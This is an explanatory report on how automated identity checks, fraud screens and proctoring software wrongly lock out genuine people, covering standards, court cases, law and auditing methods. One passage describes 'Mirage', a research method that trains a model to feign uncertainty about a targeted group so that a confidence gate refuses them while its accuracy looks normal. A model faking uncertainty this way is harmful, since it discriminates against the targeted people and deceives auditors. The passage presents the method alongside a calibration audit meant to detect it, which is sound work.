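Human review can reverse most of the software's wrongful refusals or almost none of them, depending on how much reviewers defer to the software. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account, 100 of them are impostors, and the software refuses 10% of the genuine applicants and 99% of the impostors. Reviewers then receive 990 genuine people and 99 impostors. If they examine the evidence afresh and wrongly refuse 5% of the genuine people, about 50 remain locked out. If they instead uphold nine out of ten refusals, 891 remain locked out. Reviewers have a motive to defer, because an impostor they approve may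 show up later as a loss, while a genuine customer they refuse may just leave.

Even careful reviewers can fall behind when many cases arrive at once. A bank customer with another account could perhaps wait several weeks, but a courier who can't work until the review ends may run out of money.

An appeal is the last step, and people can use it only if they know that someone has made a decision, what it was based on and where to send a complaint.

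### What the NIST standard requires

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out unusually detailed rules for what happens after a refusal. It is the volume on identity checks in SP 800-63-4, the digital identity standard that NIST published in July 2025 for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. Other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. In the document, "SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation, so a refused person's chances can depend on which word NIST chose.

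| Subject | Operative words | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric performance for each group | "no more than 25% worse than the performance for the overall population" | Yes |
| Errors and exceptions | "SHALL document their operational processes" | Yes |
| Human help after a failed face match | "SHOULD offer trusted referee services" | No |
| Alternatives at the middle assurance level | "SHOULD deploy more than one pathway" | No |
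| Complaints | "SHALL provide mechanisms for the redress of applicant complaints and problems" | Yes |
| Access to those mechanisms | "SHALL be easy for applicants to find and use" | Yes |

A face matcher must falsely match no more than one pair in 10,000 and falsely reject no more than one genuine user in 100. No group's false rejection rate may be more than 25% higher than the overall rate, so a matcher that rejects 0.6% of genuine users overall may reject no more than 0.75% of any group. Providers must have an independent body test their algorithms periodically, assess them under conditions similar to real use, and publish the results, at least in summary. They must use one fixed threshold for everybody, so they can't meet the 25% limit by setting a lower threshold for a group that the matcher rejects too often.

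But the rule compares each group with an overall population that includes the group itself. Suppose half of the users are women and the matcher rejects 1.25% of women and 0.75% of men. The overall rate is 1%, and the women's rate is exactly 25% above it, so the system complies even though it rejects women two-thirds more often than men.

The standard requires providers to consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance. It does not require them to consider disability, so a matcher could fail on most people with facial paralysis and still pass. The standard also requires liveness checks to let through fewer than 7% of attacks, but sets no equivalent limit on how many genuine people they may reject.

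Document checks have looser limits. The software may reject up to 10% of the genuine cards it processes, and a card it can't process doesn't count toward that limit. A provider at the maximum for both document checks and face matching would turn away 10.9% of genuine applicants if the failures were independent. That is about the same as the rate for the best product in the GSA's study of real users, so the standard allows for many people needing another way to prove their identity.

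The alternative after a refusal is often a "trusted referee", a trained person who can approve applicants whom the normal process fails. Temoshok and colleagues give examples of people who may need one, including disabled and older people, people without a home or a bank account, and victims of identity theft. Providers that use referees must tell the public how to reach them. But the rules only recommend offering referees, both after a failed face match and after a failed fraud check. A provider could document an exception process without referees and still comply, as long as it had a working route for complaints. The rules on redress set no deadline for answering a complaint.

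Human review is compulsory in one situation. Some providers search a new applicant's face against everyone already enrolled, to catch people who register twice. If the search finds a match, a person must confirm it before the provider can refuse the applicant, because the match could be a twin.

At the middle of the standard's three assurance levels, a provider may also skip automated face matching. An employee can compare the applicant with the photo on the card, in person or by video, or the provider can mail a code to an address that it has validated. In most of the United States, the code works for up to 21 days. An applicant who gets stuck online can receive a "continuation code" to finish the process in person without starting again.

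### Keeping impostors out of the fallback

Every fallback that admits genuine people can also admit impostors. In the example of 10,000 applicants, the software accepts one of the 100 impostors. If the other 99 reach human reviewers, who accept 10% of them, about ten more get in, making the total about 11 instead of the one admitted by the software alone. Criminals can also fail the automated check on purpose if they expect the employee on the video call to be easier to fool.

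This is a good reason to secure the fallback, and much of NIST's text on referees is about how to do that. Providers must train referees to recognise forged documents and compare faces, and retest them every year. Providers must also record why a referee became involved, what evidence the applicant showed and what the referee decided. Because a referee could take a bribe, providers also need controls against collusion by their own staff.

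With the posted code, anyone who steals a stranger's details would also have to intercept the stranger's mail, which is slow and hard to do thousands of times. Temoshok and colleagues consider this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks, but they warn that a relative could open the letter and that a criminal could have the mail forwarded. The provider has to record whether it used a code or a visual comparison and tell the agency that relies on the check. An agency that pays out large sums could then ask for more proof.

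Another safeguard is to send a notice to the applicant's validated address after a successful check, with instructions for anyone who did not apply. The notice can't keep an impostor out, but it gives the real person a chance to stop the damage early.

Some safeguards could shut out the people the fallback is meant to help. On video calls, providers must add random requests that a deepfake would struggle with, such as moving an object between the camera and the face. A person with paralysis or a severe tremor may be unable to do this. NIST also lists distress and confusion among the signs that somebody is manipulating the applicant, but a genuine applicant who has just failed the same check five times may well show both. A referee needs the discretion to choose a different request and the time to find out why someone is upset.

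### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. At first the app did not regularly ask him for selfies, but the checks became more frequent, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. In 2021 Uber told him it was removing his account because of "continued mismatches" between his pictures.

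Frequent checks can make a wrongful refusal likely even when the error rate is small. If software wrongly rejects a courier 2% of the time and the errors are independent, he has an 18% chance of being rejected at least once in ten checks and a 64% chance in 50. An operator that treats repeated mismatches as evidence of account sharing, without allowing for the number of checks, will eventually suspect many honest couriers.

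EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, a statement from Britain's equality regulator, describes how the courier, Manjang, was suspended after a failed check and then an automated process. The regulator found that Uber had not told him about the process or given him an effective way to challenge it. Uber later restored his access but never fully explained how that happened.

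Manjang, who is Black, brought a claim for race discrimination on 1 October 2021. Uber asked the employment tribunal to strike it out, and the tribunal refused. In a passage that Manjang's union, ADCU, has published, Judge Frazer noted that the reasons Uber gave the tribunal for deactivating Manjang's account were inconsistent with those it had given him at the time. Uber attributed the inconsistency to human error. They settled in March 2024, before a final hearing that was due to last 17 days.

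Because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether automated face verification had caused Manjang to lose access. Microsoft, which supplied the face recognition, had previously acknowledged that its software worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. But Uber said its check included "robust human review", and theHRDIRECTOR quotes an Uber spokesperson as denying that the automated verification was the cause. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* reports that Uber used the check to meet its British licensing requirements, so the company may not have been able to drop it.

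The case is better evidence about recovery than about bias. Manjang got his account back and received a payment, but the settlement took two and a half years of litigation, with funding from his union and the regulator. Few couriers could afford such a claim on their own. The Discrimination Law Association points out that it may need an expert to analyse the software and that employment tribunals do not award costs to the winner.

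### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, which checked through the webcam that a student was present and then monitored the student for cheating. She said it often failed to detect her face and several times shut her out during an exam, so she had to log in again. She suspected the cause was her dark skin and complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

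In December 2022 the institute made an interim ruling in Pocornie's favour. This was the first time it had found enough evidence to presume algorithmic discrimination. Pocornie could not inspect the software, so the institute let her rely on general research showing that face detection works less well on dark skin, and on the undisputed fact that she had experienced some problems. The university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated against her.

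The university's evidence up to then was weak. Proctorio had commissioned an outside study that reportedly found no discrimination, but the study was not public, so nobody could check it. The university's own login data was not enough to properly compare Pocornie's experience with that of other students.

The final ruling, in October 2023, found instead that the software had not discriminated against the student. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university showed her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software in advance, because the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic.

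The university lost on another point, its handling of her complaint. It had left the complaint unanswered for seven months, and the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the finding more mildly, as a failure to handle the complaint with enough care. The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure.

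The final ruling concerned the causes of one student's difficulties, so it doesn't establish that Proctorio works equally well on every skin colour. Equality law generally doesn't help a student shut out by glasses or a poor connection, or someone with an old phone. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, presents the case as an example of how hard it is to prove algorithmic discrimination.

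Even if Pocornie had won completely, the institute's decision would not have been binding, and it could not have fined the university or awarded her damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). But by shifting the burden of proof, the institute made the university produce evidence that Pocornie could not have obtained herself.

### Pragya Prasun and the instruction to blink

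In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor who could not blink, went to a branch of ICICI, an Indian bank, to open an account. Staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph", according to NDTV's *How acid attack survivor's KYC struggle led to top court's landmark verdict*. A customer refused online might go to a branch for help, but the employees at this one applied the same test as the software.

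She and other survivors took the matter to India's Supreme Court, which heard it together with a petition from Amar Jain, who is blind. Mahadevan (2025) gave the court's judgment on 30 April 2025 in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*. The petitioners described similar barriers across the country's "know your customer" checks, which people must pass to open a bank account or buy a SIM card. Customers might have to line up their face with a frame, read out text from the screen or enter a one-time code within 30 seconds. Jain also objected to the rejection of applications when someone prompts the customer, which can be an obstacle for blind customers who ask for help.

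The respondents did not really dispute the principle. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, explained that the checks exist to stop money laundering and terrorist financing, and the court accepted that purpose. Mahadevan also notes that the authorities committed to meeting accessibility standards. The court held that the petitioners had a statutory right to reasonable accommodation, and that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty.

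It then issued 20 directions, several of which correspond to steps on the recovery path:

- The Reserve Bank must issue guidelines on ways to prove liveness other than blinking.
- Phone companies' customers must still be able to use a paper-based check.
- Dedicated helplines must guide disabled people through the process by voice or video.
- A designated human officer must have the power to "override automated rejections" where accessibility problems prevented verification.
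- Regulated companies must undergo periodic accessibility audits and include blind people when they test new apps and features.

The power to override goes further than NIST's standard, which only recommends a human referee after a failed face match. But the court set no deadline for the review, and an officer who can override a rejection may still choose not to. According to the judgment, the central bank's rules already allowed a video check that did not require blinking, so part of the problem was that customers like Prasun did not get it.

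The authorities quickly issued formal responses. In May 2025 the Department of Telecommunications' *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025) passed the ruling on to phone companies. In August the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its rules so that a liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". It also banned rejections "without application of mind" and told officers to record the reasons for any rejection. The amendment doesn't require officers to give those reasons to the customer, who may need them to know what to try next.

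### What the EU AI Act covers and leaves out

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. Several common gates are not on the list.

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Confirming that someone is the person they claim to be | No, if that is the software's sole purpose |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, under an exception to the entry on credit scoring |
| Deciding who gets, keeps or loses essential public benefits | Yes, if a public authority uses the software or someone uses it on the authority's behalf |
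| Detecting cheating during exams | Yes |
| Deciding whether to end someone's work contract | Yes |

A bank's selfie check therefore falls outside the list, however many genuine customers it rejects. The exclusion makes some sense, because lawmakers were mainly worried about software that picks people out of a crowd without their knowledge. A one-to-one check is far less useful for surveillance, but it can do more to cut someone off from a service.

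The same selfie check could be part of a listed use. Software that monitors students for cheating is on the list, so Proctorio, for example, would probably qualify. If a platform feeds failed selfies into software that decides which couriers to remove, that software may qualify too, although the face matcher alone would not.

The exception for fraud detection is part of the entry on credit scoring, so a welfare agency can't simply rely on it. An agency's fraud screen is probably high-risk if it helps decide whether to reduce or stop essential benefits. The Act exempts some software that only does preparatory work for a human decision, but not if it profiles individuals, as software that gives each claimant a fraud score normally does.

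For a listed use, the operator must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The developer must design the system so that these people can override its output and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied those duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in the table. Anyone who wants to rely on them would need to check the amended timetable to see whether they bind the operator yet.

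### When the law guarantees a human

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is already in force and has no exception for selfie checks. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions based on biometric identification face tighter limits.

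Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An operator can therefore avoid it by having staff make the final decision, but their involvement has to be real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that the human role in most of those decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning may apply to companies that sell fraud scores to banks.

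Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant automated decisions on more grounds than before, as long as they inform the person and provide a way to obtain human review and contest the outcome. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification. It defines a decision as automated if no human had any "meaningful" involvement, and a reviewer who just clicks to approve the score should not count as meaningful involvement.

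Disability law can help even when a human makes the decision. Under Britain's Equality Act, a service provider must make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers and must think about their needs in advance. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required consumer banks in the EU to offer identification methods that disabled people can perceive and operate. A claimant like Prasun can point to the instruction to blink and to an alternative that would work, so she doesn't need statistics about how the software treats other faces. Indirect discrimination claims usually require a comparison between groups, which is much harder to make without the operator's data.

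### Appeals and disparate impact in the United States

Americans' procedural rights are strongest against government. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. Constitutional due process applies only to public bodies, so it does not guarantee a hearing when a private bank freezes a customer's account or a courier fails a selfie check.

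Federal agencies have additional duties when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The process should not place unnecessary burdens on the person. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memo doesn't bind state unemployment offices, such as the one that made Michigan's wrongful fraud findings.

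Protection against unequal error rates has weakened. In US law, "disparate impact" means a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group, much like indirect discrimination in Britain. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing the laws against it. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such regulations. A person who claims a state agency's face matcher fails more often on dark skin would now usually have to prove that the agency intended to discriminate.

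An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII of the same Act in 1991, so employees can still sue under it. But Title VII protects employees and job applicants, and gig companies generally classify their couriers as independent contractors.

Disabled people have a better claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Its regulations allow eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people only if the criteria are necessary for the service. They also require reasonable changes to normal procedures unless these would fundamentally alter the service. A bank that requires customers to blink to show they are alive would have to explain why it could not accept a turn of the head, or have an employee check instead.

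## Measuring and auditing wrongful lockout

Anyone who challenges a gate needs to know how often it refuses genuine people, and the operator usually holds most of the evidence. Most published error rates are also per attempt, not per person.

### From failed attempts to locked-out people

Suppose software rejects 1% of genuine attempts and each person gets three tries. The number of people who fail all three depends on how the failures are spread:

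| Who fails | Rejected on the first try | Still rejected after three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 1% of the time | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2% of people, half of the time | 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.5% of people always, and the rest 0.5% of the time | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% of people, always | 1% | 1% |

An operator can tell which pattern it has by linking each person's attempts. If failures are random, someone who has failed once has a 1% chance of failing again. If 2% of people fail half of the time, the chance is 50% on both the second and third tries. If 0.5% of people always fail, the chance is about 50% on the second try but over 99% on the third, because nearly everyone who failed by chance has passed by then.

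Speech researchers use the term "goats" for people whom a system persistently fails to recognise. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, looked for goats in recordings from a NIST test of voice recognition. Among 39 women with at least five test recordings each, average scores differed by more than chance would explain, which showed that some women were harder to recognise than others. The quarter who were hardest to recognise accounted for 75% of the failures to recognise a genuine speaker.

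The 75% is a rough figure because it is based on only a handful of failures, about 1% of a few hundred genuine recordings at the threshold used. The researchers also ranked the women by the same scores that produced the failures, so some concentration of failures would appear by chance.

Doddington and colleagues thought that speakers probably varied along a continuum rather than falling into distinct types. They also warned that apparent differences between speakers could come from their phones. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found that in iris recognition, who counts as a goat depends on the system's settings as well as on the person. An operator therefore has to look for goats in its own records, since another company's list would not be much use.

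### What to count for each person

Suppose 10,000 genuine people start an identity check and 1,000 fail on the first try. Of those, 550 pass on a retry, 200 give up and 250 ask for a human reviewer. The reviewers admit 200 of them, and the other 50 are still locked out after 30 days.

The false rejection rate on the first try is 10%. The lockout rate is 0.5% if the operator counts only the 50 people who used every route, and 2.5% if it includes the 200 who gave up. Some of those 200 might have passed with a reviewer's help but may not have known one was available. The operator should report abandonment separately so that readers can calculate both rates.

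Time to recovery is also easy to misreport. In this example 750 people recover, 550 of them within minutes by retrying. The median recovery time is therefore a few minutes, even though the other 200 may have waited more than a week. An average also leaves out anyone who never recovers. A report is more informative if it gives the number of the 1,000 who are still locked out after an hour, a day, a week and a month.

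### Failing at every service

Someone whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, unless both banks use software that fails on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this:

H = (share of people who fail at every service) / (product of the services' failure rates)

If three banks each reject 5% of genuine customers and their errors are independent, one customer in 8,000 fails at all three, and H is 1. If the banks share a vendor whose software always fails on the same people, one customer in 20 fails at all three, and H is 400.

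Using different vendors may not prevent shared failures. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems from several large companies. On one set of 30,000 spoken commands, the systems from IBM, Google and Microsoft had error rates of 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1%. All three failed on about 300 of the same recordings, compared with about one if their errors had been independent.

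Some recordings may have been unclear. Toups and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of system or person can be easy for another. In a separate test on pictures of faces, they had no trouble labelling examples that all three systems got wrong.

Software improvements did little for the cases that every system got wrong. When one system became more accurate, on average only 10% of its gains were on cases that the other two had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected. A vendor can therefore report a falling error rate after mostly helping people who could already use a competitor's system.

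Those tests counted recordings and images rather than people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) tracked real applicants across employers that all used screening software from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Some of them may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs, so the 4% figure is not a false rejection rate.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using a variety of hiring algorithms would leave many fewer people unemployed. Each employer still hires its top candidate from those who remain, so a different algorithm mainly changes who gets the job. This argument is much weaker for most safety gates because a bank, for example, can open an account for every genuine customer. If three banks wrongly reject different people, fewer people have no account.

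No bank can calculate H on its own, because it sees only its own refusals. A shared vendor could, but it would have to track people across banks. A less intrusive method is to have the same volunteers try several services, as the GSA's study of identity checks did with five products. If the products' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one of the 3,991 participants to fail all five, so even ten such people would be strong evidence of a shared weakness.

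### How big a gap can chance produce?

A difference between two groups' rejection rates may be real, or it may reflect chance in who took part in the test. Fatima and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the role of chance in the GSA's results. 1,000 times, they drew a new sample of the same size from the real participants, allowing repeats, then recalculated every group's rejection rate and recorded the largest change in any group's rate. They set the margin of error at a value that these changes rarely exceeded, which ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points depending on the product.

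Rates in small groups vary the most from sample to sample, and the same margin applies to every group, so including one small group makes real differences harder to detect in all groups. The best product, Marmot, rejected 10.5% of participants, with a margin of 4.5 points. If it had rejected 14.9% of one group, 42% more than average, that would still have counted as equitable in the study. NIST's limit for face matching allows a group's rate to be 25% above the overall rate. At Marmot's rate, that is a difference of 2.6 points, too small for the study to detect.

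Chance distorts league tables even more, because they compare the best result with the worst. Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The table shows the average gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Cases per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
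| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

With ten groups of 100, an auditor should expect a gap of about nine points from a gate that treats everyone equally. Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test, in which the auditor shuffles the results among the groups many times, keeping group sizes fixed, and checks how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. The auditor should also publish each group's error rate, number of cases and 95% interval.

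A bootstrap interval around the best-to-worst gap does not solve the problem. In simulations with ten groups, these intervals never included a true gap of zero, because the worst rate minus the best can't be negative. They included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. This criticism does not apply to the GSA's margin, which compares each group with the overall rate.

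Sabadin and colleagues also calculated that if most groups have a 10% error rate, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. More accurate gates need larger tests. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, reliably distinguishing a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 people in each group.

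### Thirty people and no failures

Few auditors could find 200 people with the same rare facial condition. Suppose an auditor finds 30, and the gate accepts them all. The true rejection rate could still be close to 10%, since a gate with a 10% rate would have a 4% chance of accepting all 30 (0.9^30). After n tries without a failure, the rate could be as high as roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 people and no failures.

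A small test can still find a cause of wrongful lockout, such as a liveness check that requires a blink. For rare conditions, it makes more sense to have each volunteer try every available route, then record where they get stuck and fix that step.

For larger groups, an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), sets out how to report differences in biometric performance. It covers matching errors, failure to enrol (when a system can't register someone at all) and failure to acquire (when it can't get a usable image or recording). It also covers processing time, which matters to someone whose session may expire.

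The standard applies to laboratory tests of algorithms, trials of whole systems and checks of systems already in use. It also covers thresholds, purchasing and statements of statistical uncertainty. An auditor does not need to know how the algorithm works but needs specific demographic information about the population, which many operators do not collect. Because the standard is about demographic groups, an operator could follow it and still miss people locked out because of an old phone or an unusual combination of traits.

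### Who is missing from the data

Genuine people who give up can disappear from the results, as they did in the GSA's study. Suppose 4,000 people finish a test and 10% of them fail, while another 1,000 drop out, of whom 40% would have failed. The true failure rate is 16%, not 10%. Testers can reduce this problem by recording the step at which each person dropped out and asking a sample of them why.

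People who never apply leave no record with the operator. They may have no smartphone, or they may have heard that the app rejects people like them. The operator can look for them by comparing applicants with everyone who is eligible. If people over 75 make up 12% of those eligible for a benefit but only 5% of online applicants, the online check may be putting them off. They may also prefer the telephone, so the agency would have to ask them why they don't apply online.

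Other genuine people remain in the data with the wrong label. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated company records, includes a task about couriers who steal orders. The agent has to review 308 couriers whom a risk engine has warned but not deactivated. GPT-6 Astra built several models from past cases and counted a courier as a thief if staff had confirmed a theft or if the engine had deactivated the account.

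On later cases with labels of the same kind, a model ranked a labelled thief above a labelled non-thief about 93% of the time. But the engine may have deactivated honest couriers, and a model that repeats the engine's mistakes scores well on this test. The prompt recommended these labels, so the example is better evidence of how the mistake happens than of what the agent would do unprompted. The agent acknowledged in its note that the labels did not prove intent.

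### Releasing a random share of blocked cases

An operator can estimate how many blocked cases were genuine by letting a small random sample through. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how the payments company Stripe uses this method.

In Manapat's illustration, 100,000 of 1,000,000 payments score above the threshold for blocking. The company lets a random 5% of them through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent. The sample is one in 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and 20,000 were legitimate. Another 890,000 legitimate payments scored below the threshold, so the false rejection rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%. Without the release, the company would know how many payments it had blocked but not how many of those were legitimate.

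Releasing every blocked payment at the same rate wastes money on obvious fraud. Stripe's method releases more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest fraud scores, then weights each one by 1 divided by its chance of release. A payment with a 20% chance counts as five, while one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000. These very large weights made Stripe's estimates unstable, because a single payment could shift the result when it entered or left the 90-day measurement period.

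This design can also miss lockout. If a screen wrongly gives high scores to payments from an honest group, such as residents of one hostel, the operator will almost never release them. A minimum release rate at every score would help, but it would also let through more fraud.

If each blocked payment has a separate 5% chance of release, a thief who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat recommends deciding once per checkout session whether to release payments. An operator measuring lockout would do better to decide once per person, because releasing one payment does not show what would have happened if the person had normal access.

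The same data can improve the next model. A company that trains only on payments it allowed will mostly see the kinds of fraud its old model missed, as Manapat pointed out in an earlier abstract. Released payments restore some of the missing examples, both fraudulent and legitimate.

Releasing blocked people at random can cause real losses, and the operator may not bear them. Manapat suggests a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud that the company knowingly allows. But when a cardholder disputes a payment, the loss often falls on the shop that made the sale. Some gates should not release anyone at random. For example, a carmaker cannot let a random share of apparently drunk drivers onto the road to measure how many crash.

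Investigating a blocked case is safer than letting it through, when staff can establish the truth that way. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers can learn the wrong signs of fraud if they investigate only the most suspicious claims. It recommends choosing claims at random, while giving those that look more suspicious a higher chance of selection. A benefits agency could choose blocked claims to investigate in a similar way. An age-check company could pay a sample of refused users to prove their age in person.

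### What an auditor can learn with different access

An outside auditor may have no more access than an ordinary customer. More cooperation from the operator makes it possible to measure more.

| Method | Access needed | Good for measuring | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | The product and volunteers | Failures anywhere in the process | People who would not volunteer |
| Paired prompts | The ability to send messages | The effect of one change in wording | Which part of the system caused it |
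| Complaint records | Complaints to the operator or a regulator | Ways in which people get stuck | People who stay silent |
| Log audit | Linked records of each person's attempts | Lockout, abandonment and recovery time | People who never start |
| Cryptographic proof | The operator's cooperation, but not its model | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Whether refusal was the right default |

Complaints are often the earliest sign of a problem, as when drivers complained that their cars mistook narrow eyes for closed ones. But they are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because their number also depends on how easy it is to complain. An operator that hides its complaint form will receive fewer complaints even if it locks out just as many people.

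Logs are the best source for the per-person measures if the operator links retries, reviews and appeals to the same individual. Logs rarely include the person's ethnicity or disability, but an auditor can collect this information through a voluntary survey of a sample of users, including people who were refused.

### Paired prompts and Amazon's Rufus

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) needed only a new customer account to audit Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or said customers were asking, and used software to rewrite them in five English dialects. They also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, then sent all 720 versions by hand through the mobile app.

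A response from Rufus counted as a failure if it expressed uncertainty or was wrong. Rufus gave wrong answers significantly more often to questions in African American, Indian or Singaporean English than to questions in standard American English. A notable cause was leaving out the word "is", which is normal in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus gave a wrong answer 6% of the time. When the question was "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 69% of the time, usually by searching for other products.

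The 69% is 25 failures in 36 prompts. Many of those prompts were versions of the same questions, so they are not 36 independent tests, but the difference is very large. The result also gives Amazon a specific fault to fix. Rufus failed to help in these cases but did not refuse on safety grounds, so the audit does not show that it blocks speakers of these dialects. Software produced the dialect text, and Harvey and colleagues caution that their results concern text, not the people who speak that way.

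A test for dialect bias should compare texts that differ only in dialect. In one widely used set of tweets, paid workers translated African American English into standard English, but in more than 10% of the pairs the original contained more swear words than the translation. A study that used these pairs could mistake a chatbot's reaction to swearing for a reaction to dialect.

Sending messages by hand is slow, so the researchers also built a copy of Rufus from another company's model and instructions they had found online. Its expressions of uncertainty agreed with the real chatbot's over 90% of the time. But the copy could not look up Amazon's products, so they could not use it to measure wrong answers.

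### Proving that uncertainty is genuine

All these audits assume that a gate's uncertainty is genuine. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a company could fake it. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could train its model to be unsure about them, then send them into a slow review instead of openly rejecting them. The researchers demonstrated the method but do not accuse any real lender of using it.

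The Mirage training method leaves the model's behavior unchanged for most people. For the targeted group, it pushes the model's probabilities towards an even split, with a small bonus ε for the correct answer. With C possible answers, the correct one gets a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C. For a loan with two possible outcomes and ε = 0.2, that is 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 60%. The model still picks the right answer, but a gate that requires 80% confidence will refuse everyone in the group.

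One test targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the tampering and 93.7% after. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

The tampering shows up in the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Predictions made with 60% confidence should be right about 60% of the time. The proposed audit sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. In the loan test, the two differed by about 11 percentage points in the bin where the tampering had placed the targeted cases.

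Companies may not want to reveal their models to an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. The company first commits to a model, so it can't swap in another during the audit. It then proves that it ran this model on the auditor's test cases and calculated the bins correctly. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within an agreed tolerance.

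For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. The researchers estimated that the proof would require 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per photo for a model that estimates age from faces, so 1,000 photos would take almost four days.

The test cases must also include enough of the people the company targeted. When the researchers removed those people from the data, the tampering became much harder to detect. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

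The method also cannot detect the most common problem with fail-closed gates. A model passes if its confidence is 60% for people who were rare in its training data and it is right about them 60% of the time, even if the gate refuses all of them.

### Figures an operator should publish

Some operators already publish an error rate. Stripe's *How we built it* states that its fraud screen, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. The article also puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000, so even if Radar caught all of it, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. The 0.1% is a rate per payment, without a breakdown by group, so readers can't tell whether the errors are spread across millions of cardholders or fall repeatedly on a few.

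At a minimum, an operator should publish these figures for each gate every year:

- the number of people who started the check, and the shares who passed on the first try, passed on a retry, gave up or went to a fallback
- the estimated share of genuine people still locked out after a day, a week and 30 days, with and without those who gave up
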